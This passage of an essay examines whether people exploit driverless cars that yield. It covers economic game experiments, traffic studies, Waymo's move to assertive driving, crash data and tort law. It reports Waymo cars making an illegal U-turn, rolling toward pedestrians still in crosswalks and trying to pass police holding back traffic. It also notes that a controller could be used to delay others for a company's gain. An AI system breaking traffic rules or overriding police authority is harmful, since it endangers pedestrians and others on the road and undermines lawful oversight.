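A car can yield to an exploiter without rewarding her more than it has to. Suppose she steps out 150 feet ahead of a car traveling at 30 miles per hour and needs five seconds to clear its lane. If the car stops at once, other people may follow her across. It could instead slow to 15 miles per hour and reach her path a little under six seconds after she steps out, just after she has left it. At that speed it needs only about 17 feet to stop, so it can still brake if she falls or turns back. Slowing won't deter her, because she crosses just as quickly as if the car had stopped, but it delays the car less and doesn't leave a stationary car for others to walk in front of.

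Sounding the horn is often a better first step, because it also warns someone who hasn't noticed the car. It doesn't help a deaf pedestrian, and it can be a nuisance. In Britain it is an offense to sound a horn at night in a built-up area, which Sugden lists among the laws that drivers often break.

Reporting a breach afterward, as Templeton proposed, puts nobody in danger, but Britain has never had a jaywalking law, so there may be no offense to report. Some respondents to the consultation wanted a new offense of obstructing automated vehicles, with the cars' recordings as evidence. The commissions had already written that restricting pedestrians to make up for the cars' shortcomings "does not appear justified at this time."

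Manufacturers could also make their cars hard to recognize. If half the cars on a street have human drivers who fail to stop once in 500 times, and the rest are driverless and always stop, a pedestrian who can't tell them apart faces a one in 1,000 chance that any given car won't stop. The driverless cars would then benefit from other drivers' carelessness without adding to it. Driverless Futures, a research group that answered the consultation, reported that some developers oppose labels because people may behave differently around a labeled car. It also cited the computer scientist Toby Walsh's principle that autonomous systems should identify themselves. Hiding driverless cars may be tolerable on a road where the rules are the same for everyone, but the benefit shrinks as the share of human drivers falls.

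Manufacturers have a reason to make their cars too assertive, because they sell to passengers and not to pedestrians. Fox told the commissions about informal conversations in which a car maker known for "assertiveness and masculinity" showed interest in programming its cars to match. The research agency Transport Systems Catapult feared that companies would compete to save time by making their cars cut in more aggressively. A regulator could prevent this by limiting how closely and how fast a car may approach someone in its way.

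## Do people take advantage of machines that yield?

The argument for sometimes refusing to yield depends on the assumption that people will exploit a machine once they know it gives way. Millard-Ball predicted this from a model in which everyone looks after their own interests, but people are often more considerate than that. Drivers stop to let strangers merge, though they will probably never meet again. If people were equally considerate toward machines, a car could yield almost every time and lose little.

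### Games for small sums of money

*Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) tested this in nine experiments where online participants played simple games for money. The clearest result comes from the Trust game. The first player can end the game immediately, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide the outcome. The second player either gives both players 70 points or takes 100 and leaves the first player with nothing. Each point was worth two cents, so the selfish choice earned the second player 60 cents more than sharing.

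Some of the 403 participants played against another person and others against an AI agent, which the researchers had programmed to cooperate as often as people did in the same role. Among second players, 75 percent shared the points after a person had trusted them, but only 34 percent did after the AI agent had.

People might cooperate less with a machine because they expect it to act selfishly and want to protect themselves, or because they expect it to cooperate and want to exploit that. In the Trust game, second players choose after the first player has already cooperated, so distrust can't explain a selfish choice. Karpus and colleagues also asked participants to predict the other side's move. Among second players, 79 percent expected a human to cooperate and 83 percent expected an AI agent to. First players have nothing to gain by betraying anyone but must trust the other side, and they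 cooperated about equally with humans (74 percent) and AI agents (78 percent).

In the researchers' version of Chicken, which is closer to an encounter on the road, both players choose at the same time. If both yield, each gets 70 points. If only one insists, that player gets 100 and the other gets 20. If both insist, neither gets anything. Among 204 participants, 69 percent yielded to a human and 56 percent to an AI agent. Distrust of the AI agent would have led people to yield to it more often, because someone who expects the other player to insist does better by yielding. Among participants who predicted that the other player would yield, 73 percent yielded to a human and 57 percent to an AI agent.

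| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75 percent | 34 percent |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 percent | 36 percent |
| Chicken | 69 percent | 56 percent |
| Stag Hunt | 86 percent | 80 percent |
| Reciprocity, final choice | 43 percent | 22 percent |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by acting selfishly whatever the other does, though both do better if they both cooperate than if they both act selfishly. The Stag Hunt tests whether people simply want to beat machines. In that game, a player whose partner cooperates earns 100 points by cooperating too, but only 50 by acting selfishly, which leaves the partner with nothing. The small gap in the Stag Hunt was not statistically significant, so people seem to exploit machines for gain rather than for the pleasure of winning.

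Karpus and colleagues designed the Reciprocity game so that a player could betray a partner who had just taken a risk to help her despite having no prospect of extra profit. Only about 50 people in each group reached that choice, but the gap between the groups was large, and those who betrayed the AI agent reported much less guilt than those who betrayed a person. The researchers suggest that people may not see a program's cooperation as a sacrifice, and so feel no need to make one in return. They also note that a driverless car can't give anyone an angry look.

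The result for Chicken is the most relevant to yielding and also one of the weakest. The 13-point gap barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance on a one-sided test. When the researchers repeated the game with 214 people and different descriptions of the AI agent, more people yielded and the exploitation was weaker. They attributed this partly to greater caution during the pandemic. The Trust result held up among 422 new participants, half of whom learned that the agent earned money for an institution.

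Hurting an institution is still different from making a passenger late for work. Karpus and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave better if their selfishness clearly hurt a particular person. A pedestrian might hesitate to stop a driverless taxi if she could see the person inside checking the time, but she would have no such sympathy for an empty one on its way to a pickup. The stakes were also tiny. Insisting at the wrong moment in this game of Chicken cost 40 cents, and even then most people yielded to the AI agent.

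Karpus and colleagues warn that people may exploit AI more readily if companies and lawmakers advertise it as unconditionally benevolent. They consider letting machines pass as human, much as some developers prefer unlabeled self-driving cars, but worry that people who can't tell whether they are dealing with a person might start treating other people worse.

### Different results in Japan

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 participants in Japan with the 604 Americans who had played the same two games in the earlier study. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Japanese participants cooperated with humans and AI agents at almost the same rate, 41 and 42 percent. In the Trust game, 66 percent of second players shared the points with a human and 56 percent with an AI agent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

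The researchers conclude that the American pattern is absent in Japan. This conclusion is somewhat stronger than the Trust game supports, because with a sample of that size, the results would still be compatible with a real gap of 20 points. The evidence for a difference between the countries is stronger. Japanese second players shared with the AI agent far more often than American ones did (56 percent versus 34 percent), and the gap between their treatment of humans and machines was significantly smaller. Before collecting the data, the researchers had predicted exploitation in Japan too, though perhaps less of it.

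After the games, Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner felt bad if the partner was human but not if it was a machine. Japanese participants felt much the same in both cases. Karpus and colleagues can't tell from their results which feature of life in Japan makes the difference, because by "culture" they mean only the country where someone lives. A popular explanation is that Buddhist and animist traditions make people in Japan more inclined to think objects have souls, but the researchers also cite a review of 50 studies that found people in Japan and Korea view robots less positively than people in Western countries do.

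This still suggests that people do not automatically exploit machines. If exploitation depends on whether people feel guilty, it could become more or less common as they get used to driverless cars. A manufacturer might also need to make its cars yield less readily in one country than in another. But the Japanese participants did not play Chicken, so these results are a poor basis for deciding how a car should behave in Tokyo.

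### Drivers who cut in

On a real road, someone who misjudges the other side risks a crash instead of losing 40 cents. Traffic recordings show how people behave under that risk, but not what they expected.

*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares how closely human drivers cut in front of Waymo's driverless cars and in front of other human drivers. In 25,906 traffic scenes recorded by the Waymo cars, each about nine seconds long, the paper identifies 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of the Waymo car and 3,172 in front of another human driver nearby. The median gap was 7.58 meters (about 25 feet) in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 meters (about 31 feet) in front of a human driver.

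A two-meter difference matters at highway speed, but the two groups overlap heavily. The standardized effect was 0.22, which researchers usually call small. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the gap in front of the Waymo car would be shorter about 57 percent of the time. The difference remained when Alhuraish and colleagues compared only cars traveling at similar speeds.

They think some drivers deliberately exploit the cars' caution, while others may just have learned that the cars brake reliably. Several details make deliberate exploitation less certain:

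- Gaps under five meters were rarer in front of the Waymo car, at 9.1 percent of cut-ins against 14.4 percent. Drivers who thought they could do as they liked should have taken more of these very short gaps.
- The typical driver who cut in was going about 7 kilometers per hour faster than the Waymo car and so was pulling away from it, which makes a short gap less dangerous. Alhuraish and colleagues read the speed difference as a sign of exploitation, but it may only mean that people were overtaking a slower car.
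- A car that leaves a long space ahead gives others room to move in close to its bumper. The researchers admit that they can't easily separate this effect from the drivers' intentions.

Changing lanes is also usually legal. A driver who takes a shorter gap because the car behind brakes well may not have broken any rule, so many of these drivers would not be exploiters in the sense that matters for right of way.

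Alhuraish and colleagues also cite a 2022 field experiment by Shubham Soni and colleagues (not the Soni who works with Fox). Drivers accepted smaller gaps and followed more closely when they interacted with an automated car, which Soni's team attributed to drivers exploiting the car's defensive driving. Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, describe it as a "Wizard of Oz" experiment in the Netherlands, meaning that a person secretly drives a car that participants believe is automated. Unlike traffic recordings, this method lets researchers keep the driving the same and change only what participants believe about the car.

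Other studies that Rahmani and colleagues review had more mixed results. In one field experiment, drivers who trusted the technology followed an automated car more closely, but skeptics did not. In another study, aggressive drivers were more likely than others to exploit automated cars. Several analyses of traffic recordings found that people leave less space behind automated cars than behind human drivers, but Jiao and colleagues argued in a 2024 paper that biases in how the cars collect data, or differences among drivers, could explain this. Following closely is in any case a poor measure of exploitation, because the car in front gives up nothing unless the driver behind hits it.

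If aggressive drivers do most of the exploiting, an average over all drivers understates the trouble they cause. If one driver in 50 always forces his way in, such drivers can hold up a yielding car many times a day while barely changing the average.

### Pedestrians and a very slow car

Soni and Fox had 27 volunteers each make 20 crossings in front of a real, small self-driving car. The car followed the Sequential Chicken model, so it sometimes slowed for them and sometimes kept going. For safety, it moved at 0.2 meters per second, less than half a mile per hour. The volunteers had to put one foot on each floor tile, which slowed them by a similar proportion. A passenger held a switch that cut the motor when released.

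The researchers recorded 572 moments when the car and the pedestrian were on course to meet, and the pedestrian eventually went first in 57 percent of them. That percentage is not a good measure of boldness, because the experimenter started the car closer after a pedestrian had won and farther away after she had lost, to produce more contests.

The model best fitted the pedestrians' behavior if they considered a collision with the car no worse than losing three seconds. People would accept a much longer delay to avoid being killed, so these pedestrians must have been confident that the car would not hurt them. They may have been avoiding only the discomfort of having it come close, the milder deterrent that Camara and Fox proposed.

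The passenger had to stop the car three times in 540 crossings. The pedestrians involved said afterward that they had been testing the passenger on purpose and would have been less aggressive without the safety switch. They pushed forward because they trusted someone to stop in time, which is how Millard-Ball expected people to treat driverless cars. But these were only three cases, in an experiment that practically invited people to try. Soni and Fox also did not test a car that always yields, so their results can't show whether a firmer car gets through more often.

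Researchers did not observe people stepping out against a red signal in front of a driverless car at normal speed in any of these experiments, so the evidence that anyone would do so is indirect. People take more from machines than from each other when they have little to lose, at least in the United States, and drivers leave driverless cars somewhat less room. A pedestrian who wrongly expects a car to stop has far more to lose than either group.

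### Whether firmness works

In a simulator experiment, fifty licensed drivers from New York City wore virtual reality headsets and met a driverless car at an intersection with yield signs. The car matched each driver's speed as it approached, so both arrived at about the same time. One version always yielded, and another never did. A third responded to the driver, using a neural network trained on encounters between humans to decide when to go and when to wait.

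In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used the data to model how drivers accelerate and brake. They also counted who went first in each scenario, and adding up the counts gives a simple test of firmness.

| Version of the car | Human went first when the car had priority | Human went first when the human had priority | Human went first when priority was unclear |
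|---|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 54 of 75 (72 percent) | 61 of 75 (81 percent) | 36 of 49 (73 percent) |
| Responds to the driver | 34 of 75 (45 percent) | 52 of 75 (69 percent) | 30 of 50 (60 percent) |
| Never yields | 3 of 71 (4 percent) | 4 of 74 (5 percent) | 3 of 50 (6 percent) |

The car that never yielded nearly always went first, even when the human driver had priority. Drivers gave way because they had little choice, and cars on public roads should not behave this way.

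When the car always yielded, the priority rule made little difference. Drivers went first 81 percent of the time when they had priority and 72 percent when they didn't. With the responsive car, the difference was 24 percentage points. This fits the argument that a right of way works as a convention only while people expect some resistance. The responsive car was not very aggressive, since it still let the human go first in nearly half of the encounters where the car had priority.

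A driver who went ahead of the always-yielding car was not necessarily exploiting it. The car yielded whatever the driver did, and many people would reasonably take that as an invitation to go first. The drivers also knew that a crash in the simulator couldn't hurt them.

Rahmani and colleagues looked for the same effect on real roads. They compared about 2,600 encounters at all-way stops, using recordings from Waymo's cars and from a more cautious fleet that the ride-hailing company Lyft ran in Palo Alto. They conclude that human drivers took advantage of Lyft's cars more often than Waymo's.

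One of their measures is how hard a car would have had to brake to avoid a human driver who crossed ahead of it. The average was 0.65 meters per second squared for Lyft's cars and 0.39 for Waymo's. Both are gentle, and the average between human drivers in the Lyft recordings was almost as high as for Lyft's cars, at 0.61. On this measure, people treated Lyft's cars about as they treated each other, and Waymo's cars rather better. The researchers also say that drivers who were due to arrive second more often sped up and went first when they met a Lyft car, but they base this partly on looking at graphs. The two fleets also drove in different cities. Overall, the comparison favors firmness only slightly.

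Caution caused a different problem in the same recordings. Human drivers needed to brake harder when a driverless car crossed before them than when another human did. Rahmani and colleagues suspect that people braked late because they couldn't tell whether the car was going or waiting. If that is right, assertive driving helps partly by making the car's next move obvious, and that benefit would exist even if nobody wanted to exploit the car.

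### When people get used to a firm car

Any benefit from firmness may fade as people learn what the car will do. In *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025) had 45 people online and 10 people at a driving simulator each meet an automated car 36 times, on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The car tried to make the human slow down, for example by moving into their lane, and it treated each meeting as if it were the first.

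This worked at the start. By the end, the online participants, who chose from a menu whether to yield or pass, passed the car significantly more often. The drivers at the simulator also got farther along the road. Sagheb and colleagues had made these drivers practice without the automated car until they reached expert scores, so better driving skill probably doesn't explain the change. The exception was the online roundabout, where people rarely yielded even at first, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, and the change over time was not significant.

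Hansen expected people to get used to lurching cars in the same way. The simulated car posed little threat, since participants lost only points in a collision.

However, Sagheb and colleagues rewarded the car in this experiment for slowing people down, whether or not it had the right of way. People may learn to resist a car that keeps getting in their way but still accept one that takes its turn. The roundabout result is weak evidence for this, because participants who believed they had priority were hard to influence from the start.

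Sagheb and colleagues also designed a controller that accounts for how each move will change the person's later behavior. In further tests, including one in which 20 people drove alongside a simulated car, it kept its influence on people across repeated interactions better than existing methods did. A company could use such a controller to stop drivers from going out of turn, or to get its own passengers home faster by delaying everyone else. The method works equally well for both, so someone outside the company would have to check how it was being used.

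### Waymo becomes more assertive

Waymo has tried a more assertive driving style on public streets. In June 2025, the news site SFist, citing the *San Francisco Chronicle*, reported that the company's taxis had started to roll forward at crosswalks when a pedestrian had nearly finished crossing. Most human drivers do this too, though it is technically illegal. David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told the *Chronicle* that an assertive driver is more predictable because it does what other people on the road expect, and that the change had made the cars safer.

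By December, Waymo's cars had become noticeably more assertive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, described one car that set off from a four-way stop alongside the car in the next lane to avoid waiting its turn. Another accelerated as soon as a man in a crosswalk had passed its front end. Police in San Bruno pulled over a third for an illegal U-turn. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive." He said this was necessary for expanding in a city as busy as San Francisco because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic.

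Bindley compares the cars to a nice guy who is tired of people taking advantage of him, but Margines and Ludwick gave different reasons for Waymo's change of style. They cited predictability, disruption and shorter trips, and neither said that people had been exploiting the cars. The change is therefore weak evidence that exploitation had become a serious problem, although a company might not want to advertise that its cars are easy to exploit.

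The behavior people noticed is also mixed. A car that promptly takes its turn at a stop sign is using its right of way, but one that jumps the queue or makes an illegal U-turn is not. Ludwick said that the cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, as a human driver would. This sensibly resolves a conflict between two traffic rules and has little to do with yielding. Rolling toward a pedestrian who is still in the crosswalk is the most worrying of these behaviors, because the pedestrian has priority until she reaches the other side.

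### What the crash record can show

By Waymo's own count, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Compared with human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death, 82 percent fewer that caused any injury, and 93 percent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. In a post on September 24, 2026, Waymo estimated that at least 841 people avoided injury as a result.

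These totals are cumulative, so they combine miles from before and after the change in driving style. A spokeswoman told Bindley that the cars had driven 100 million driverless miles, so most of the total came after people had begun to notice the new behavior. If injury crashes had become twice as frequent after the first 100 million miles, an 82 percent reduction would have shrunk to about 71 percent by June. It stayed at 82 percent in Waymo's update at 170 million miles, its update at 220 million (Waymo, 2026), and its latest one. Over the same updates, the reduction in serious crashes rose from 92 to 94 to 95 percent. The new style evidently did not make the cars much more dangerous overall.

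A smaller effect could easily go unnoticed. If injury crashes had become a tenth more frequent over those later miles, the reduction would have fallen by only about one percentage point, and better software could have canceled that out. Waymo updated its software repeatedly during this period and expanded into new cities and airports. The reduction in injury crashes is 90 percent in San Francisco but 65 percent in Los Angeles, so even driving more of the miles in one city and fewer in the other would change the overall reduction. To isolate the effect of assertiveness, Waymo would have to compare the old and new styles at the same time on similar streets.

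The comparison also omits some harm that assertive driving could cause, because it counts only crashes in which something touched the Waymo car. If the car pushed into a gap and two other drivers collided while avoiding it, their crash would not be counted. The crash record also doesn't show how often people cut in or stepped out in front of the cars, before or after the change.

At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, against an expected 404 for human drivers. The gap was much smaller for crashes where the front of one vehicle hit the back of another, with 88 against an expected 169. This could mean that human drivers run into cautious cars that brake unexpectedly. If so, a more assertive car might get hit less often, as Margines's argument would suggest. But the totals do not show which vehicle hit the other, or whether the figure for these crashes has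 improved since the cars became more assertive.

*Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (Benzinga, 2026) describes an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 through 2024, all before the change in driving style. It found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers across four markets, although the rate in Austin was higher than the human rate. A matching study of 2025 and 2026 would be useful, but it would have to separate the effect of assertiveness from everything else that changed.

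Another limit, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo's human benchmarks also exclude freeways, where the company had problems in November.

### The restrictions of November 2026

On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety." *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the department cited three cars that had entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The department said this kept happening despite earlier corrective action. It also cited a car that had tried to pass highway patrol officers on Highway 280 while they were holding back traffic. Waymo replied that the incidents near the construction site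 had caused no collisions or injuries.

Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. Safety problems had now led it to halt freeway rides in California twice that year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. At the end of the month, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the company had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix.

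The new style may not have caused all this. The department's stated reasons concern construction zones and a police traffic break, not how the cars treat people who contest their priority. The recalls are not evidence of a link unless someone shows that the defects came from the change. A car that drives into a closed lane has no claim to be there, and it may simply have failed to recognize the closure. The car that tried to get past the police on Highway 280 does sound impatient, but it could also have failed to recognize the officers. If it did recognize them and tried to pass anyway, the fault would be more serious than excessive assertiveness toward other road users, because the officers had the authority to stop it.

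## Does liability make exploitation unprofitable?

Someone who deliberately pulls out or steps out in front of a car may have to bear most of the cost if it hits them. If that risk deters people from exploiting driverless cars, the cars can brake for everyone and leave the courts to decide who pays for any collisions. The risk probably deters people around human drivers, who sometimes fail to stop. People have much less to fear from a car that almost always stops, because they will hardly ever have a collision to pay for.

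### When one side moves first

Brown argues for the no-duty rule by judging each party on the assumption that the other is being careful. On the road, though, one party often acts first and the other can see what he has done. Visscher (2008), in *The Legal Duty to Incorporate Mistakes of the Victim*, gives the example of a driver getting out of a parked car. He can check his mirror far more easily than everyone else can keep their distance from parked cars. But once he has opened the door without looking, an approaching driver may be able to prevent the accident more easily than he can, by swerving or braking.

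The economists Donald Wittman (1981) and Steven Shavell (1983) modeled accidents in which one party acts first and the other responds. In Shavell's model, the first party anticipates that response. A rule that gets the second party to prevent an accident can therefore encourage the first party to create the danger.

In *The Missing Theory of Variable Selection in the Economic Analysis of Tort*, Anderson uses the example of a railway that runs past a farm to explain the problem. Suppose the cheapest way to prevent fires is for the railway to buy engines that don't throw sparks. If it doesn't, the farmer can still prevent them by leaving a gap beside the track. A court that makes the railway pay for every fire gives the farmer no reason to leave the gap. If the court instead takes the bad engines as given and blames the farmer for planting too close, he will leave the gap, and the railway will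 never buy better engines.

William Landes and Posner suggested a compromise in which the farmer has to respond only if the danger is very conspicuous. Anderson objects that this encourages the railway to throw sparks conspicuously. A pedestrian who steps out in plain view, 150 feet ahead of a driverless car, exploits the same weakness. Anderson doubts that any general theory can settle which rule is better, because the answer depends on what each precaution costs in a particular kind of accident.

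Visscher is more definite about cases where the careless victim moves first. If the law requires the other party to correct for her carelessness, she will normally take too little care. The other party then has to take too much, and bears the extra burden. Visscher applies this only to people who could reasonably have been more careful, which excludes small children. His model also assumes that damages fully make up for an injury. People would not step in front of a truck that might fail to stop just because they expected damages, but the assumption matters less if the truck is almost certain to stop.

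### A driver at a stop sign

Suppose a driver at a stop sign wants to pull out in front of a driverless car that has the right of way. Waiting would cost him 10, and making the car brake would cost its owner 30. A collision would do 200 of damage, all of it to the driver's car. Under comparative negligence, a jury would put 60 percent of the fault on him, so he would bear 120 of the loss and recover 80.

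He should wait, because pulling out would save him 10 but impose a cost of 30. Once he has pulled out, the car should brake, because 30 is much less than 200. The table compares four rules, assuming that the car's software does whatever is cheapest for its owner, that the car fails to stop once in every 1,000 times it brakes, and that courts treat this failure as the owner's fault.

| Rule | What the owner pays if the car doesn't brake | What the car does | What pulling out costs the driver, on average |
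|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | 0 | Keeps going | 200 |
| Last clear chance | 200 | Brakes | 0 |
| Comparative negligence, 60/40 | 80 | Brakes | 0.12 |
| Wittman's marginal cost liability | 200 | Brakes | About 30 |

Under contributory negligence, the driver waits, but only because the car would hit him if he pulled out. Nobody should build a car that wouldn't brake for him, and if the car does brake, his average cost under the same rule falls from 200 to 0.20, so he pulls out.

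Wittman's proposal gives both sides a reason to do the right thing. A driver who pulls out must pay the car's owner the 30 that his move costs, so he would rather wait. If he pulls out anyway, the car brakes, because its owner would have to pay for the damage if it didn't. The driver would also bear any loss that happened even though the car had responded properly. Ordinary damages can't achieve this, because they only divide the loss from a collision, and the driver's move costs the owner something even when there is no collision.

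Wittman thought dividing the loss by fault would always leave at least one party with too little reason to take care. Visscher is more hopeful about this approach, called comparative negligence, where Wittman's rule is impractical. If the second party responds properly and an accident still happens, the first party is the only one at fault and recovers nothing. This discourages people from making mistakes that others can't correct, but an exploiter chooses a moment when the car can easily correct for him.

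### Why reliability matters more than fault

If the approaching vehicle had a human driver who stopped in time in 90 percent of cases, pulling out would lead to a collision one time in ten. The expected liability of the driver pulling out, meaning his average share of the loss, would be 10 percent of 120, or 12. That is more than the 10 he loses by waiting, so he waits. If the approaching vehicle is a driverless car that stops in time in 99.9 percent of cases, his expected liability is only 0.12, so he pulls out.

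| How often the car stops in time | Expected cost if he bears 60 percent | Expected cost if he bears everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 12 | 20 |
| 95 percent | 6 | 10 |
| 99 percent | 1.20 | 2 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.12 | 0.20 |

If the driver bears 60 percent of the loss from a collision, he gains by pulling out when the car stops in time more than about 92 percent of the time. A harsher jury would make little difference. Even if he bore the whole loss, he would gain by pulling out when the car stops more than 95 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent, his loss from a collision would have to reach 10,000, or 1,000 times his loss from waiting, before he had a reason to wait. Liability that pushes manufacturers to build more reliable cars therefore also reduces the expected loss from exploiting those cars.

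These figures fit a minor collision between two vehicles. A pedestrian has far more at stake, and a failure rate of one in 1,000 should be more than enough to keep her on the curb if she knows about it. But she would stay there mainly to avoid injury. Liability law only affects how much of her loss someone else pays for, and few people think about that before crossing a street.

### Grady's six conditions

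Grady's argument that people can rarely profit from deliberately shifting the burden of care onto others dates from 1988. As Barnes and McCool report it, anyone who tries this has to be certain of several things:

1. The other party can see the negligence.
2. The other party will see it early enough to respond.
3. The response will work well enough to make the plan worthwhile.
4. There is a relatively long time in which to respond.
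5. The plan creates no risk to third parties for which the planner would be liable.
6. The planner runs no risk of being injured.

According to Anderson, Grady considered railway fires unusually well suited to such schemes, although economists had treated them as a typical accident. A railway can run bad engines for years in full view of the farmers, who have plenty of time to move their crops.

Grady also thought that existing legal doctrines could deal with many of the schemers who remained. The most important is recklessness, which is worse than negligence because it involves a much greater risk. A reckless victim recovers nothing under contributory negligence and bears a larger share of the loss under comparative negligence. A reckless defendant can't escape liability because the victim was merely negligent. Deliberate burden-shifting should therefore be unprofitable if courts treat it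 as reckless.

Barnes and McCool doubt that courts would always find it reckless to rely on others to avoid a collision. A driver who pulls onto a straight, quiet road at night without looking may know that he is relying on others to avoid him, but the risk may be too small to count as reckless. This is a serious problem with driverless cars because the better a car is at stopping, the less dangerous it is to pull out in front of it, and the harder it becomes to call the person who does so reckless.

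It can also be hard to prove what someone was thinking. In Dutch law, an employer is not liable for an accident caused largely by an employee's conscious recklessness. Visscher describes a carpenter who kept leaving the scaffolding although his employer and other workers had told him several times to stay on it. He fell through the roof more than two meters from the scaffolding, where he had no work to do. In 1996 the Dutch Supreme Court still let him recover damages, because it wasn't clear that he had realized how reckless he was being.

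Grady suggested two other doctrines. A court could find that the schemer's deliberate misconduct was the accident's only proximate cause, meaning the only cause close enough to carry legal responsibility. Barnes and McCool find this awkward, because the other party's failure to respond came later and so was closer to the injury. Alternatively, a court could find that the schemer had assumed the risk, a defense against people who knowingly accept a danger. But assuming a risk usually means accepting that the other party won't protect you, and the schemer is counting on that protection.

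These doctrines can do little to deter drivers from exploiting a car that reliably yields, even if courts apply them perfectly, because they take effect only after a collision. At most, they make the driver at the stop sign bear the whole loss, which raises his expected cost from 0.12 to 0.20.

### The hunter who did not duck

The case that most troubled Barnes and McCool was *Junker v. Ziegler* (1986). Gerald Junker and Albert Ziegler were in separate blinds at a commercial goose-hunting club in southern Illinois, with Ziegler about 200 yards uphill. Each blind was visible from the other, and Junker knew he was within range. Ziegler fired at a goose, and it came down toward the ground between them. His guide told him he could shoot again. A pellet from the second shot hit Junker in the left eye, and he eventually lost all vision in it.

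Barnes and McCool think the physical conditions for burden-shifting may have been present. Junker knew after the first shot that someone was firing in his direction, and he could have taken cover with almost no trouble. Ziegler, who wanted the goose, was in no danger. Barnes and McCool suggest that Junker was so likely to duck that the court may not have considered Ziegler reckless.

The Illinois Supreme Court's opinion supports only part of this. Ziegler said he thought the other blind was out of range, and he had relied on the guide, so there is little sign that he was counting on Junker to take cover. Junker also sued him only for negligence, so the court didn't need to decide whether Ziegler was reckless. A doctrine meant to catch deliberate schemes doesn't help a victim who doesn't raise it, and a victim often can't know that there was one.

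Barnes and McCool also get the outcome wrong when they write that the Illinois Supreme Court reduced Junker's recovery to about $39,200. That amount came from the jury's verdict, which put his damages at $112,000 and his share of the fault at 65 percent. The trial judge found that the evidence didn't support such a large share and ordered a new trial. The Supreme Court agreed with the judge about the fault but saw no reason to retry the amount of the damages.

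The court still held that a jury could blame Junker for not taking cover. It said he had no duty to anticipate anyone's negligence but did have "a duty to protect himself once the danger became known." Under the first verdict, Ziegler, who fired the shot, would have paid 29 percent of the reduced award, or $11,368, which was about a tenth of the loss. The club's owner would have paid the rest of the award. The case shows that a careless first mover can pay for little of the harm even when someone is badly hurt, whether or not he planned it that way.

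### Grady's conditions and a reliable machine

Grady and Barnes and McCool had human beings in mind. They did not extend the six conditions to driverless cars, but the conditions look much easier to meet with driverless cars than with people.

A driver who pulls out in front of a driverless car has much less reason than the sedan driver in *Haeg* to worry that the other vehicle will react too late, because he can see that it is driverless and its sensors cover every direction. He also doesn't need to give it much warning. With the reaction times assumed earlier, a driverless car traveling at 30 miles per hour needs 56 feet to stop, compared with 109 for a car with a human driver, so the "relatively long" time that Grady thought necessary falls to little more than a second.

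The third condition, that the response must work, is also easier to judge with driverless cars. Human drivers differ, and a person at a stop sign knows nothing about the driver coming toward him. A fleet of driverless cars may run the same software, so anyone who has watched a few of them stop has good evidence that the next one will, though he should be less confident on an icy road.

Risk to third parties is more of an obstacle. If the car brakes hard, its passenger may be hurt or a truck may hit it from behind, and the passenger or the truck's owner could sue the person who pulled out in front of the car. He can reduce this risk by pulling out early enough that the car only has to brake gently.

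Barnes and McCool consider the sixth condition, danger to the planner, the most serious obstacle to exploitation on the road. A reliable driverless car removes most of the danger from that car, but not from others. A pedestrian who steps out in front of a driverless taxi may still have to cross a second lane, where a human driver may be looking at a phone. In mixed traffic, careless human drivers probably protect driverless cars from exploitation better than any of Grady's doctrines do.

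Grady's demand for certainty also seems too strict, because the driver at the stop sign needs to be only about 92 percent sure that the car will stop. Many people may still wait because they are considerate, as Barnes and McCool expect, but those who aren't will face few of Grady's practical obstacles.

### No collision, no claim

When the car stops in time, its owner usually has no claim for damages. Negligence law compensates people for harm, and American courts seldom award damages for lost time when nobody was hurt and nothing was damaged. Anderson cites the legal economist Susan Rose-Ackerman's observation that the law sometimes treats careless victims better than careful ones. It reimburses victims for harm caused by someone else's negligence, but not for what they spent on preventing it. A driver who fails to brake for someone running a stop sign may recover part of the cost of repairing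 her car, but she would get nothing for braking in time.

Even if courts allowed such claims, hardly anyone would bring them. At $20 an hour, four seconds of a passenger's time are worth about two cents. The 40 passengers on a bus delayed that long lose 89 cents in total, far less than a lawsuit would cost. Class actions deal with small losses by combining the claims of many victims against one wrongdoer. They would not help a fleet of driverless cars, which loses a few cents to each of many people and would have to find and sue them separately.

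### Fines

Wittman saw that damages alone could not implement his rule, so he looked to criminal penalties to supplement them. As Visscher explains, a fine can punish the conduct itself, so the police can penalize a drunk driver who hasn't hit anyone. Wittman thought the size of the fine should reflect the extra care that the offense forces on other people.

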